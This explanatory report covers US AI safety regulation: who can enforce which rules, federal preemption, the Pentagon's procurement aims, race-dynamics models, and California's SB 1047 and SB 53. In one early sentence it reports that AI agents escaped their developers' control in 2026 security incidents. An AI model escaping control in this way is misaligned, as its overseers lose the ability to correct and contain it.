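# What US companies and the US military want from AI safety rules, and why

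## The actors, and what makes a safety rule binding

AI safety rules limit how people build, release and use artificial intelligence, to prevent accidents, misuse and the loss of human control over it. In the United States, the companies that build the most capable AI and the military that buys it both strongly influence those rules. Both say they want AI to be safe, but they disagree about who should set the limits and whether outsiders should be able to enforce them.

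AI safety rules became a central issue in American politics in 2026. In a run of security incidents, AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks without constant human supervision, escaped their developers' control, according to *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, an AFP report in The Straits Times. In November, 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Much of the argument since then has been about whether a rule is binding, which many American AI safety rules are not. A binding rule is one that an outside authority can enforce with a penalty, an order or a court judgment.

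### The companies

Frontier developers train the most capable general AI models. The main American ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google; Meta; and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They sell access to their models by subscription or usage, though Google and Meta still earn most of their revenue from advertising. Lawmakers tend to identify these firms by how much computing power they use in training. The FRONTIER Act, the leading House bill, would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Most start-ups would never use close to that much computing power.

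Nvidia sells the chips on which most of these models run. Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out computing power in their data centres. The federal rules that affect Nvidia most concern where its chips may go, and have little to do with how a model behaves. Bloomberg's Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia made $2.4 billion from selling less advanced chips to China and the surrounding region in the three months to October. Venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz own shares in AI start-ups and profit when they grow, so they care about rules that apply to companies too young to have a compliance department.

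Defence technology firms sell to the military first. Anduril builds drones and other autonomous weapons. Palantir sells software that combines military data. It owns the Maven Smart System, which the Army licenses to analyse satellite images and drone footage (Toh, 2025, *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*). These firms are now harder to distinguish from the frontier developers, because the developers also sell to the military.

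### The defence side

"The Pentagon" is shorthand for the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that the newer name is a secondary designation under a September 2025 executive order. The department is made up of several bodies with different jobs, and they may not all want the same thing from a safety rule.

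The Secretary's office makes policy. Pete Hegseth runs it, with a deputy and several under secretaries below him. The under secretary for policy originated the department's rules on autonomous weapons, and the deputy secretary at the time approved the current published version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The Joint Staff advises the Secretary and the President and works out what the forces need in common, but it commands no troops. The services (the Army, Navy, Air Force and so on) buy the equipment and train the people who use it. The 11 combatant commands do the fighting. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced another command, the Autonomous Warfare Command, to build autonomous systems and supply them across the military, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

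The Chief Digital and AI Office spreads AI tools through the department and helps decide how systems get approved. In September, Hegseth told its head to set up, with the chief information officer, a single approval process for counter-drone systems within 30 days and to cut approval times to days or weeks, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*.

The intelligence agencies, above all the National Security Agency (NSA), are partly responsible for testing AI models for national security. The NSA belongs to both the Pentagon and the intelligence community. In June 2026, President Trump used the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to give the Secretary, acting through the NSA's director, and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing and verifying such systems. Some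 of those methods may be classified, which would prevent the public from judging how demanding they are.

Congress oversees all of this. It sets the budget and passes a defence act every year, and its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examines programmes and recommends changes but cannot order them. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the GAO made two recommendations, on oversight duties and on staffing, after an October review of military AI projects. Individual members can also ask questions, but a letter from one senator is not binding. In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the department would reduce the risks if a revised weapons policy cut testing short or limited human judgement over the use of force.

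### Who can enforce which rule

Nine kinds of rule turn up in the American debate. Ranked from the weakest outside enforcement to the strongest, they run roughly like this:

| Kind of rule | Example | Who can enforce it | Who can change or waive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | The White House accord of September 2026 | Nobody, beyond public criticism | The company that made it |
| Company safety policy | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The company's own managers and board | The company |
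| Pentagon memo | The 2021 memo on responsible AI | The Secretary, through the chain of command | The Secretary or the deputy |
| Pentagon directive | Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons | The Secretary, through reviews by named officials | The Secretary or the deputy |
| Executive order | Executive Order 14365, on state AI laws | The President, over federal agencies | The President, at any time |
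| Treaty | The 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons | Other states, mostly by diplomacy | The member states together; any one of them can withdraw |
| Contract term | "All lawful uses" | Either party, in court | Both parties, by agreement |
| State statute | California's law on frontier developers | The state's attorney general, in court | The state legislature; Congress can override it |
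| Federal statute | Section 1061 of the defence act for fiscal 2026 | Congress, and in many cases the courts | Congress, with the President's signature or over his veto |

The ranking is about outsiders, and it can mislead about what happens inside the Pentagon. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, told KJZZ that the 2021 memo is "not a department instruction", only a signal of what staff should put into practice. Instructions assign duties. For example, one that took effect in September 2026 requires a human to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical parts of the department's software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. But a memo can also impose requirements. Hegseth's counter-drone memo set a ten-day target for legal reviews of weapons and requires anyone who waits 30 days for an answer on an approval to notify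 his front office, ExecutiveGov reports. No court would enforce either memo, but the sitting Secretary signed the counter-drone memo and set deadlines in it, whereas the 2021 memo is a list of aims from a previous administration.

Directives last longer. Directive 3000.09 dates from 2012, and the department reissued it in 2023. But the department writes the directive, grants the waivers and can replace it. Presidential orders are no more permanent. President Biden's 2024 memorandum on national security AI lasted less than two years before Trump rescinded it in NSPM-11. The new memorandum ends with the usual clause that it gives nobody a right to enforce it against the government.

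Under the Constitution, a ratified treaty is the law of the land, like a federal statute. It ranks lower in the table than that status suggests because no international court can make the US military comply, and American courts often decline to apply a treaty until Congress has written it into domestic law.

Contract terms deserve more attention than they get, because a court can hold either side to them. The White House memorandum requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable or materially modify a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that show a repeated pattern of conduct against the memorandum's policies. An agency head can grant exceptions of up to a year, and reports each one to two White House advisers. Crowell & Moring's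 *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) tells the firm's clients to expect the memorandum's general aims to become contract requirements.

A contract can also bind the Pentagon, at least on paper. If a supplier writes limits on military use into the contract, the Pentagon has to keep to them or renegotiate. That explains the department's interest in "all lawful uses", a term that lets it use an AI system for anything the law allows, with no further limits from the supplier. The government still has the stronger position, because it can usually end a contract for its own convenience, without showing that the supplier did anything wrong.

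Even a federal statute may require very little. Section 1061, whose text the policy database AGORA reproduces, requires the Pentagon to report waivers of Directive 3000.09 to the congressional defence committees. Toh calls this a small but critical step and points out that Congress did not limit the waivers themselves. "Small" seems right, since a Secretary who waives the directive and reports it on time has fully complied with the law.

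To find hard federal law on the AI industry, one has to look at chips. The Commerce Department's new export rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to data centres anywhere in the world that provide more than a set amount of remote computing to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. The rule is a regulation, which an agency makes under powers from Congress, and it carries penalties. The agency can also rescind a regulation, as Commerce did with the Biden administration's version in the document that issued the new rule.

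### Preemption

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law on the same matter. Congress can expressly bar states from regulating a subject. Even if it does not, a court can set aside a state law that conflicts with a federal one, for instance because a company could not obey both.

A federal statute can also act as a ceiling, which overrides stricter state laws, or as a floor, which overrides only weaker ones. As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act would in effect be a ceiling, because it would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November one of its two sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, published an outline that would turn this into a floor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A floor raises the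 problem of who decides whether a state law is "more protective". For example, a state might require faster incident reports than the federal law but weaker audits.

Only Congress, or an agency using powers that Congress gave it, can preempt state laws. The Trump administration has tried to get some of the effect without a statute. Executive Order 14365, issued in December 2025, created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut states with "onerous" AI laws off from part of a federal broadband fund. A legislative framework followed, as did a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission. None of these overrides a state law by itself, though a lawsuit or the loss of a grant may persuade a state to back down. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, who opposes the administration's efforts, argues that the President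 has no authority to eliminate state laws. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank friendlier to the industry, also says the authority belongs to Congress, in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026).

### Rules for developers and rules for military use

People use "AI safety regulation" to mean two things. Rules for developers govern how a company builds, tests and releases a powerful model, whoever ends up using it. One example is the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a developer's work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk" (quoted by Crowell & Moring). Rules for military use, such as Directive 3000.09, govern what the armed forces may do with an AI system, including which weapons may select and engage a target without further intervention by an operator. A company can campaign for strict rules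 on developers and have no objection to autonomous weapons, so support for one kind of rule is poor evidence of support for the other.

Laws written for civilian AI mostly do not apply to the military. The European Union's AI Act explicitly exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. California's law on frontier developers has a narrower exemption, which applies where the law strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. A broader one is hardly necessary, because the law's duties fall on the developer and the Constitution bars states from directing how federal forces operate. A company that sells a model to the Pentagon therefore generally still has to produce the safety documents California requires, but the state cannot regulate how the Pentagon uses the model. Federal guidance on civilian government AI also does not cover national security systems.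 The White House ordered a separate policy for those, consistent with the civilian one "to the extent appropriate".

The two kinds of rule can also conflict. Representative Ted Lieu plans to push an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require the companies it covers to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems. Trump's memorandum is meant to prevent any company from shutting down an AI system the military depends on unless the government approves. A supplier could perhaps satisfy both with a switch that worked only with the Pentagon's consent. It would be simpler for Congress to exempt military systems, but the act would then not cover the most consequential uses.

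### The position in early December 2026

Congress has passed no general AI safety statute. On 2 December, states were still legislating "in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The next day, Trump signed an energy permitting law that requires new data centres to plan to pay for their extra electricity or build their own supply (Neenan, 2026, *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*). The law does not address the safety of models. The defence act for fiscal 2027 was still unpublished on 4 December, but Eastland reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to it.

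The executive branch still has power over developers. In June, the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times.

Democrats take over both chambers in January with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Any AI safety statute in the next two years will therefore need either Trump's acquiescence or a good number of Republican votes.

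California, New York and Illinois have enacted safety laws for frontier developers. Connecticut's broad AI law instead covers employment, consumer systems and services for young people. State laws can be weakened after they are enacted. Colorado's legislature replaced its 2024 AI Act with a milder law based on notices before any court had ruled on the suits that xAI and the Justice Department brought.

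The Pentagon must obey the Constitution, the laws of war and whatever Congress enacts, but Congress has enacted few limits on how the military uses AI. The defence act for fiscal 2026 contains some hard restrictions. It bars intelligence agencies from using the Chinese AI model DeepSeek. Section 1654 reserves decisions to engage a target with missile defences for federal employees or the armed forces, and it bars the Secretary from buying that capability as a subscription. Most of the act's other AI provisions are about management, such as a requirement that intelligence agencies track how well their AI performs. Toh calls that framework "threadbare" compared with the Biden guidance that Trump has since rescinded.

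The rest is policy that the executive branch can rewrite. In NSPM-11, Trump ordered testing and human accountability, but he also ordered agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff "without delay", and the memorandum's firmest controls are on suppliers. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) interprets NSPM-11 and an executive order of the same week as a turn towards caution, which is at best half right for NSPM-11. Hegseth is setting up the Autonomous Warfare Command partly through internal memos. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported the latest one on 2 December. Democrats have promised intense oversight of Pentagon contracting once they control the committees, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

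## The incentives: competition, revenue, procurement and military rivalry

Companies and armed forces both have rivals, and the fear of falling behind can keep any of them from taking a precaution alone. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this problem. The model leaves out a great deal, but it shows why a developer might cut corners on safety and also want a law that stops everyone from doing so.

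### The race model

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The only drawback of precautions is therefore that they slow a team down. If µ is large, capability mostly determines who wins, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

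A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning, as opposed to letting a rival win, is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/µ. But the team might have won anyway, and in that case it now has a more dangerous AI, which costs it ε/n. The teams settle where the gain equals the cost:

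s = µ/(ne), or 1 if that comes to more than 1.

With µ = e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and five teams each choose 0.2. The risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Two teams settle at 0.5 because, if both start at 0.6, each gains 0.6 and loses 0.5 per unit of safety it gives up, so both cut safety. At 0.4, each would gain only 0.4 and still lose 0.5, so both add safety back. More teams raise the risk because each is less likely to win, and so has less reason to worry about how dangerous its own AI would be.

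Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could agree to move away from this outcome, but they do not calculate the effect of a binding rule. Their assumptions are enough to do so. The table shows this effect for two teams with µ = e = 1 and a rule that requires total safety.

| Who must obey the rule | Safety levels | Chance of winning | Risk of disaster | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
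| Neither team | 0.5 and 0.5 | 50% each | 50% | 0.25 each |
| One team | 1 and about 0.82 | 33% for the bound team, 67% for its rival | About 12% | 0.33 for the bound team, 0.54 for its rival |
| Both teams | 1 and 1 | 50% each | 0 | 0.5 each |

A rule that binds both teams doubles each team's payoff without changing its chance of winning. With five teams, the payoff rises fivefold, from 0.04 to 0.2. A purely selfish developer could therefore want the rule, but it would prefer an exemption, since a team gets 0.54 when the rule binds only its rival.

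American arguments about China usually concern a rule that binds only one side. In the model, the bound team wins less often but still does better than with no rule, because its rival no longer needs to take big risks to stay ahead. This result assumes that the rival adjusts to the rule and that losing is no worse than a disaster. If the rival stayed at 0.5, the bound team would win only 12.5% of the time and its payoff would halve. Someone who would prefer a disaster to a Chinese victory has an enmity above 1, a case that Armstrong and colleagues leave out.

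A promise is weaker than a rule because the team that makes it can gain by breaking it. If one team only pledges total safety and its rival relaxes its safety level to 0.82 in response, the first team would do best by quietly dropping to about 0.7. The rival would then cut further, and the two would drift back towards 0.5.

The paper's oddest result is that the risk rises if every team knows every team's capability, from 50% to 67% with two teams and from 80% to 83% with five. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real AI teams were effectively ignorant of their own capability. Developers now publish benchmark scores within hours of a release, so the more dangerous case probably fits better. This is a mild argument against making companies reveal how capable their unreleased models are, but not against making them publish their precautions.

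The model has one race and one winner. Real developers release model after model to paying customers, who may leave after a bad accident, and some safety work improves the product. The model also gives every pair of teams the same level of enmity and skips straight to the final outcome. A later model, *To regulate or not* (2019), adds time by requiring a set number of development rounds to win. Safe teams spend resources on safety and move at normal speed. Unsafe teams skip that spending and move faster, but risk a setback that affects only them. Changing the number of rounds lets the model distinguish a prize that is close from one that is decades away.

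People in a laboratory behave somewhat as these models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but it built up a private risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Participants' appetite for risk did not fully explain their choices. Their early choices, their opponent's actions and the fear of falling behind also mattered. Volunteers playing for small payoffs differ greatly from company directors, but the finding suggests that a company led by cautious people may still cut corners on safety once it is behind.

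### What delay costs

Developers also need revenue to cover their costs. The Los Angeles Times' *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI's IPO plans mean for the future* (2026) reports that OpenAI had raised more than $185 billion by June 2026 and was not close to making a profit. Anthropic has agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Spread evenly, the payments would be between $3.8 billion and $5.4 billion a month. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, or $5.7 billion a month, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge*.

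According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, most of that revenue depends on how much customers use the models, while many costs are fixed. A rule that delays a release by two months therefore hurts a company far more than one that requires a long report, so companies have a strong reason to accept disclosure and resist any power to block a release.

Mowshowitz's interpretation of Anthropic's share-offering document closely resembles the race model. He thinks the company plans to use its AI to build better AI, and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. He also thinks it will let outside evaluators in even if its rivals don't, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

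### Why a company may want regulation

One explanation from economics is that companies ask for regulation to gain an advantage over their competitors. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, showed that a firm can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if it raises its competitors' costs by more. The competitors have to charge more or sell less, and the firm gains customers or raises its own prices.

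Fixed costs are the simplest case. If a safety law cost every covered developer a hypothetical $50 million a year in staff, testing and audits, a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold in many of these laws, would spend 10% of its revenue on compliance. A developer with a run rate of $65 billion (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) would spend less than 0.1%. Anthropic's run rate is now slightly above $65 billion.

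The example is weaker evidence against Anthropic than it looks. A developer with $499 million in revenue pays nothing, so the law would handicap only the few companies that are above the threshold but still small. The cost would be trivial for OpenAI, Google and Meta, the rivals Anthropic has most reason to fear. If Anthropic wanted to hold back start-ups, it would want a low threshold or none, but it has proposed limiting transparency requirements to the largest developers.

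What a rule costs a company also depends on the company's current practices, as well as its size. A company that already tests its models thoroughly and publishes the results loses little when a law makes this compulsory, while a rival that has skipped the testing has to hire people and delay releases. Knowing which companies would have to change their practices therefore helps show whether a company is trying to raise its rivals' costs.

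A related idea is regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry shapes its regulation to serve its own interests. George Stigler (1971), in *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, argued that industries often seek regulation because the state can keep out new competitors in ways that no company can. A few firms with a lot at stake also organise more easily than millions of people with a little at stake each. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because it changes fast, a few companies hold most of the resources, and regulators know less than the firms they regulate. When regulators recognise this gap and ask for help, the people best able to give it work for the companies.

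*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central AI regulator, notes that regulatory capture does not require bribery. It adds that AI companies would not be the only ones trying to capture a regulator, since doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies might all want one to protect them from AI.

The best-known accusation of capture came in October 2025 from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that he accused the company of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that were hurting start-ups. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could help everyone. Clark's argument is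 stronger for the rules Anthropic actually proposed. Sacks could still answer that legislators can lower a threshold later, and that alarmed legislators may pass other laws without one.

Researchers have mostly worried about the opposite kind of capture. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about the industry's influence on American rules. The experts mainly worried that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which problems policymakers work on. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten the industry's influence over academics and nine its control of information. The interviews show what informed people believed before the fights of 2025 and 2026, but they can't show whether any company changed a law.

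Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies can use safety practices, such as evaluations, to steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) studies public comments as a source of evidence for regulators. Outside AI, Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, found that federal agencies tended to change draft rules in the direction that business commenters wanted. Comments may therefore matter more than they seem to, but none of these studies shows how much AI companies have gained from their comments.

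Companies also have more ordinary reasons to want regulation. One national standard is cheaper to follow than 50 state ones. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed California's safety bill, it said it would have preferred federal rules to "a patchwork of state regulations". A statute can also help a developer in court, because a developer that has followed an official standard can argue that it took reasonable care. A bill may go further and shield it from some lawsuits. OpenAI already faces several cases over suicides that ChatGPT allegedly triggered, according to Mint's *OpenAI warns Microsoft could be a 'risk factor' in its business*.

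AI developers also share public trust. In its share-offering document, Anthropic warned that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could bring "sweeping regulatory responses" (quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). A careful company therefore has a selfish reason to want a moderate law that restrains careless rivals before one of them causes an incident that could bring a harsh law on everyone.

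### What companies tell investors

Before selling shares to the American public, a company must publish an S-1, a document that sets out its finances and risks. Anthropic made its S-1 public on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November. OpenAI's draft S-1 is still confidential.

Several of the risks Anthropic lists come from governments. AI laws are changing quickly in many places. The Commerce Department could repeat the worldwide export restrictions that led to the June suspension of Anthropic's models, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. In *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) adds possible nationalisation and quotes a warning that the whole insurance industry might not have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

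Anthropic says its positions on AI safety could lead to investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government purchasing and staff visas, according to the Italian article *Anthropic verso il Nasdaq* (2026). The company expects to keep taking such positions anyway.

These warnings are poor evidence of what Anthropic's founders believe, but they do show which government actions the company's lawyers considered likely enough to mention. Investors can sue over a risk that a company left out, so lawyers put in everything they can think of. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that sprawling lists are common. Even so, risks take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's document, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, which owns the chatbot Grok.

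Less is known about OpenAI. It gave private investors a document about risks, which CNBC saw. According to Mint's summary, OpenAI warned them about its dependence on Microsoft, the supply of chips and its lawsuits. The summary doesn't mention regulatory risk, but the full document may well mention it.

The filings also show that the Pentagon's buying power affects some companies much more than others. SpaceX told investors that good relations with government agencies are critical to its business, whereas government contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic can afford to lose those contracts. The greater risk to Anthropic is that commercial customers may avoid a supplier that the government has called a security risk.

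### Military rivalry

The Pentagon faces its own version of the race, which international relations scholars call the security dilemma. When one state arms to protect itself, its rival cannot be sure the weapons are defensive, so it arms too, and both end up poorer and less safe. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis argued that the problem is worst when attack is easier than defence and defensive weapons look the same as offensive ones. Military AI makes it hard to tell the two apart, because much the same software can guide a drone that guards a base and a drone that attacks one. Inspectors also cannot see what a software update has changed in the way they can count missiles.

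Those who want the United States to race often treat the contest with China as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute this in *Against racing to AGI*, arguing that racing adds to the risks, that winning may be worth less than people think and, most importantly, that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. If that last point is right, the United States loses some of the lead it gains by racing as China speeds up. Their argument is philosophical, and they do not measure how Chinese leaders respond. A planner convinced that China will go as fast as it can regardless has little reason to accept it.

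The US military understandably fears falling behind, since its job is to win wars. Speed matters in battle because the side that finds and hits targets first has a large advantage. It matters in purchasing because software that takes two years to approve may be several generations old when it arrives. Speed is also a reason for autonomy, and so is the risk of jamming, because a drone that loses its radio link becomes useless unless it can carry on without its operator. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes how racing takes time and money away from safety research and encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder.

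The Pentagon also does not want suppliers to be able to veto how it uses their systems. A commander cannot rely on a system that its maker might switch off or restrict during an operation. There is also a democratic argument against such vetoes, since voters can remove a government that misuses force but not a company's chief executive. This is a good argument against letting a company decide what the military may do, but a poor one against limits set by Congress. Yet the Pentagon prefers to write its own rules, which keeps Congress out too. The central issue in the dispute over Anthropic's contract was who decides what the military may do.

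Officers have strong reasons of their own to want limits. A weapon that fails unpredictably may kill people on its own side. In 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries, which are highly automated, shot down a British and an American aircraft in Iraq, killing three airmen. Commanders are also legally responsible for the attacks they order. The law of war requires them to distinguish civilians from combatants and to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. A commander who does not know how a system picks its targets will struggle to do either. Automated systems on opposing sides could also escalate a conflict by reacting to each other faster than anyone can intervene.

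These reasons favour testing, training and human control, which a military can impose on itself without a rule that outsiders can enforce. An officer may want every weapon tested but also want the power to waive the tests when a war is going badly. The Pentagon can therefore be sincere about safety and still oppose binding rules.

### What did the position cost?

Nearly everyone in this debate has a motive to say they favour safety, so statements alone are weak evidence. A better test is to ask what they gave up for the position they state. Economists and political scientists use the term costly signal for an action that supports a stated belief because someone who did not hold the belief would lose too much by taking it. Michael Spence (1973) developed the idea for job markets, where a qualification can show ability if less able people find it harder to earn. James Fearon (1997) applied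 it to states, which can show resolve by spending money up front or by making it painful to back down later.

The loss that matters is the one the actor could expect when it acted. A pledge requires no sacrifice until keeping it hurts. Supporting a bill risks little if the company already does what the bill requires, or if the bill has no chance of passing. A company may also recover its losses later. After its trouble with the government, Anthropic sold its shares above the planned price range and was worth more than $2 trillion on its first day of trading, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Its refusal of the Pentagon's terms in February was still a risk, since nobody then knew how things would turn out. But the later success gives some support to critics who accuse the company of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling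 them dangerous. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) describes this charge.

A company can sincerely hold a belief that is also profitable. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made this case about his own company. He argued that businesses want models they can understand and control, and that the world needs the same thing to avoid disaster. Aircraft makers profit from a reputation for safety, and few people conclude that their engineers do not care about crashes. A low cost therefore doesn't settle whether a company is sincere, although a high cost is evidence that it is.

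It can also be hard to tell why a company made a costly decision. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not sell shares to the public that year and linked the delay to safety concerns about more capable systems. By early November, OpenAI had also scaled back a private funding round, from a reported target of at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*. Either safety concerns or worries about the share price could explain the delay.

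Acting on its stated values seldom costs the Pentagon money. If it says that it values human judgement in decisions to use force, the evidence to look for is a weapon that it delayed, restricted or gave up as a result.

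## State safety laws: what companies opposed and what they accepted

California's legislature has passed two general safety bills for frontier developers, and the governor wants a third before he leaves office in January. Many of the same companies took positions each time, and comparing those positions with the bills' texts helps show whether the companies changed their minds or were responding to changes legislators had made.

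### SB 1047 and its opponents

State senator Scott Wiener introduced the first bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. Its final version covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, secure the model against theft and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy the developer controlled. The bill would also have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage.

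The attorney general could have sued a developer that broke these rules. If the violation killed or injured someone, damaged property or imminently threatened public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximum would have been $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a repeat. A court could also have awarded damages or ordered the developer to change its practices.

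OpenAI opposed the bill. In August 2024 its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and might drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Kwon argued that the federal government should set the rules. Wiener replied that leaving would not help a company, since the bill applied to anyone doing business in the state.

Meta's letter focused on open models, which anyone can download and modify. Meta argued that the bill relied on safety standards that did not yet exist and would discourage developers from releasing open models. Google also sent Wiener objections. The start-up investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator campaigned against the bill on behalf of small companies. The $100 million threshold spared nearly all of those companies any direct duties, but many built on open models and had reason to worry that Meta would stop releasing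 them.

Anthropic initially said it would support SB 1047 only if Wiener amended it. It wanted him to drop a planned state agency for frontier models and have the state punish companies after a catastrophe instead of enforcing safety standards beforehand. Wiener made several of the changes. Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but said Anthropic was not certain of this.

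Musk posted on X that California should probably pass the bill. His support carried some risk, because xAI was building models large enough for the bill to cover. But xAI was also well behind OpenAI at the time, so a law that slowed every developer might have suited it.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued mainly that a law aimed only at the largest models would give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

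### What SB 53 left out

Newsom then convened a group of AI researchers, who reported in June 2025. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, built on their recommendations, according to *Executive Order N-9-26* (California Governor's Office, 2026). Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026.

| Clause | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models that took over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing to train | Developers of models over 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those above $500 million in annual revenue |
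| Safety plan | Write it, follow it and publish a redacted copy | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Release | Barred if the model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Allowed, with a published report on the model |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to carry out a full shutdown before training starts | No requirement |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | No requirement, but the developer must describe its use of outside evaluators |
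| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protects employees and contractors | Protects employees who work on safety risks |
| Largest penalty | 10% of training computing costs, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

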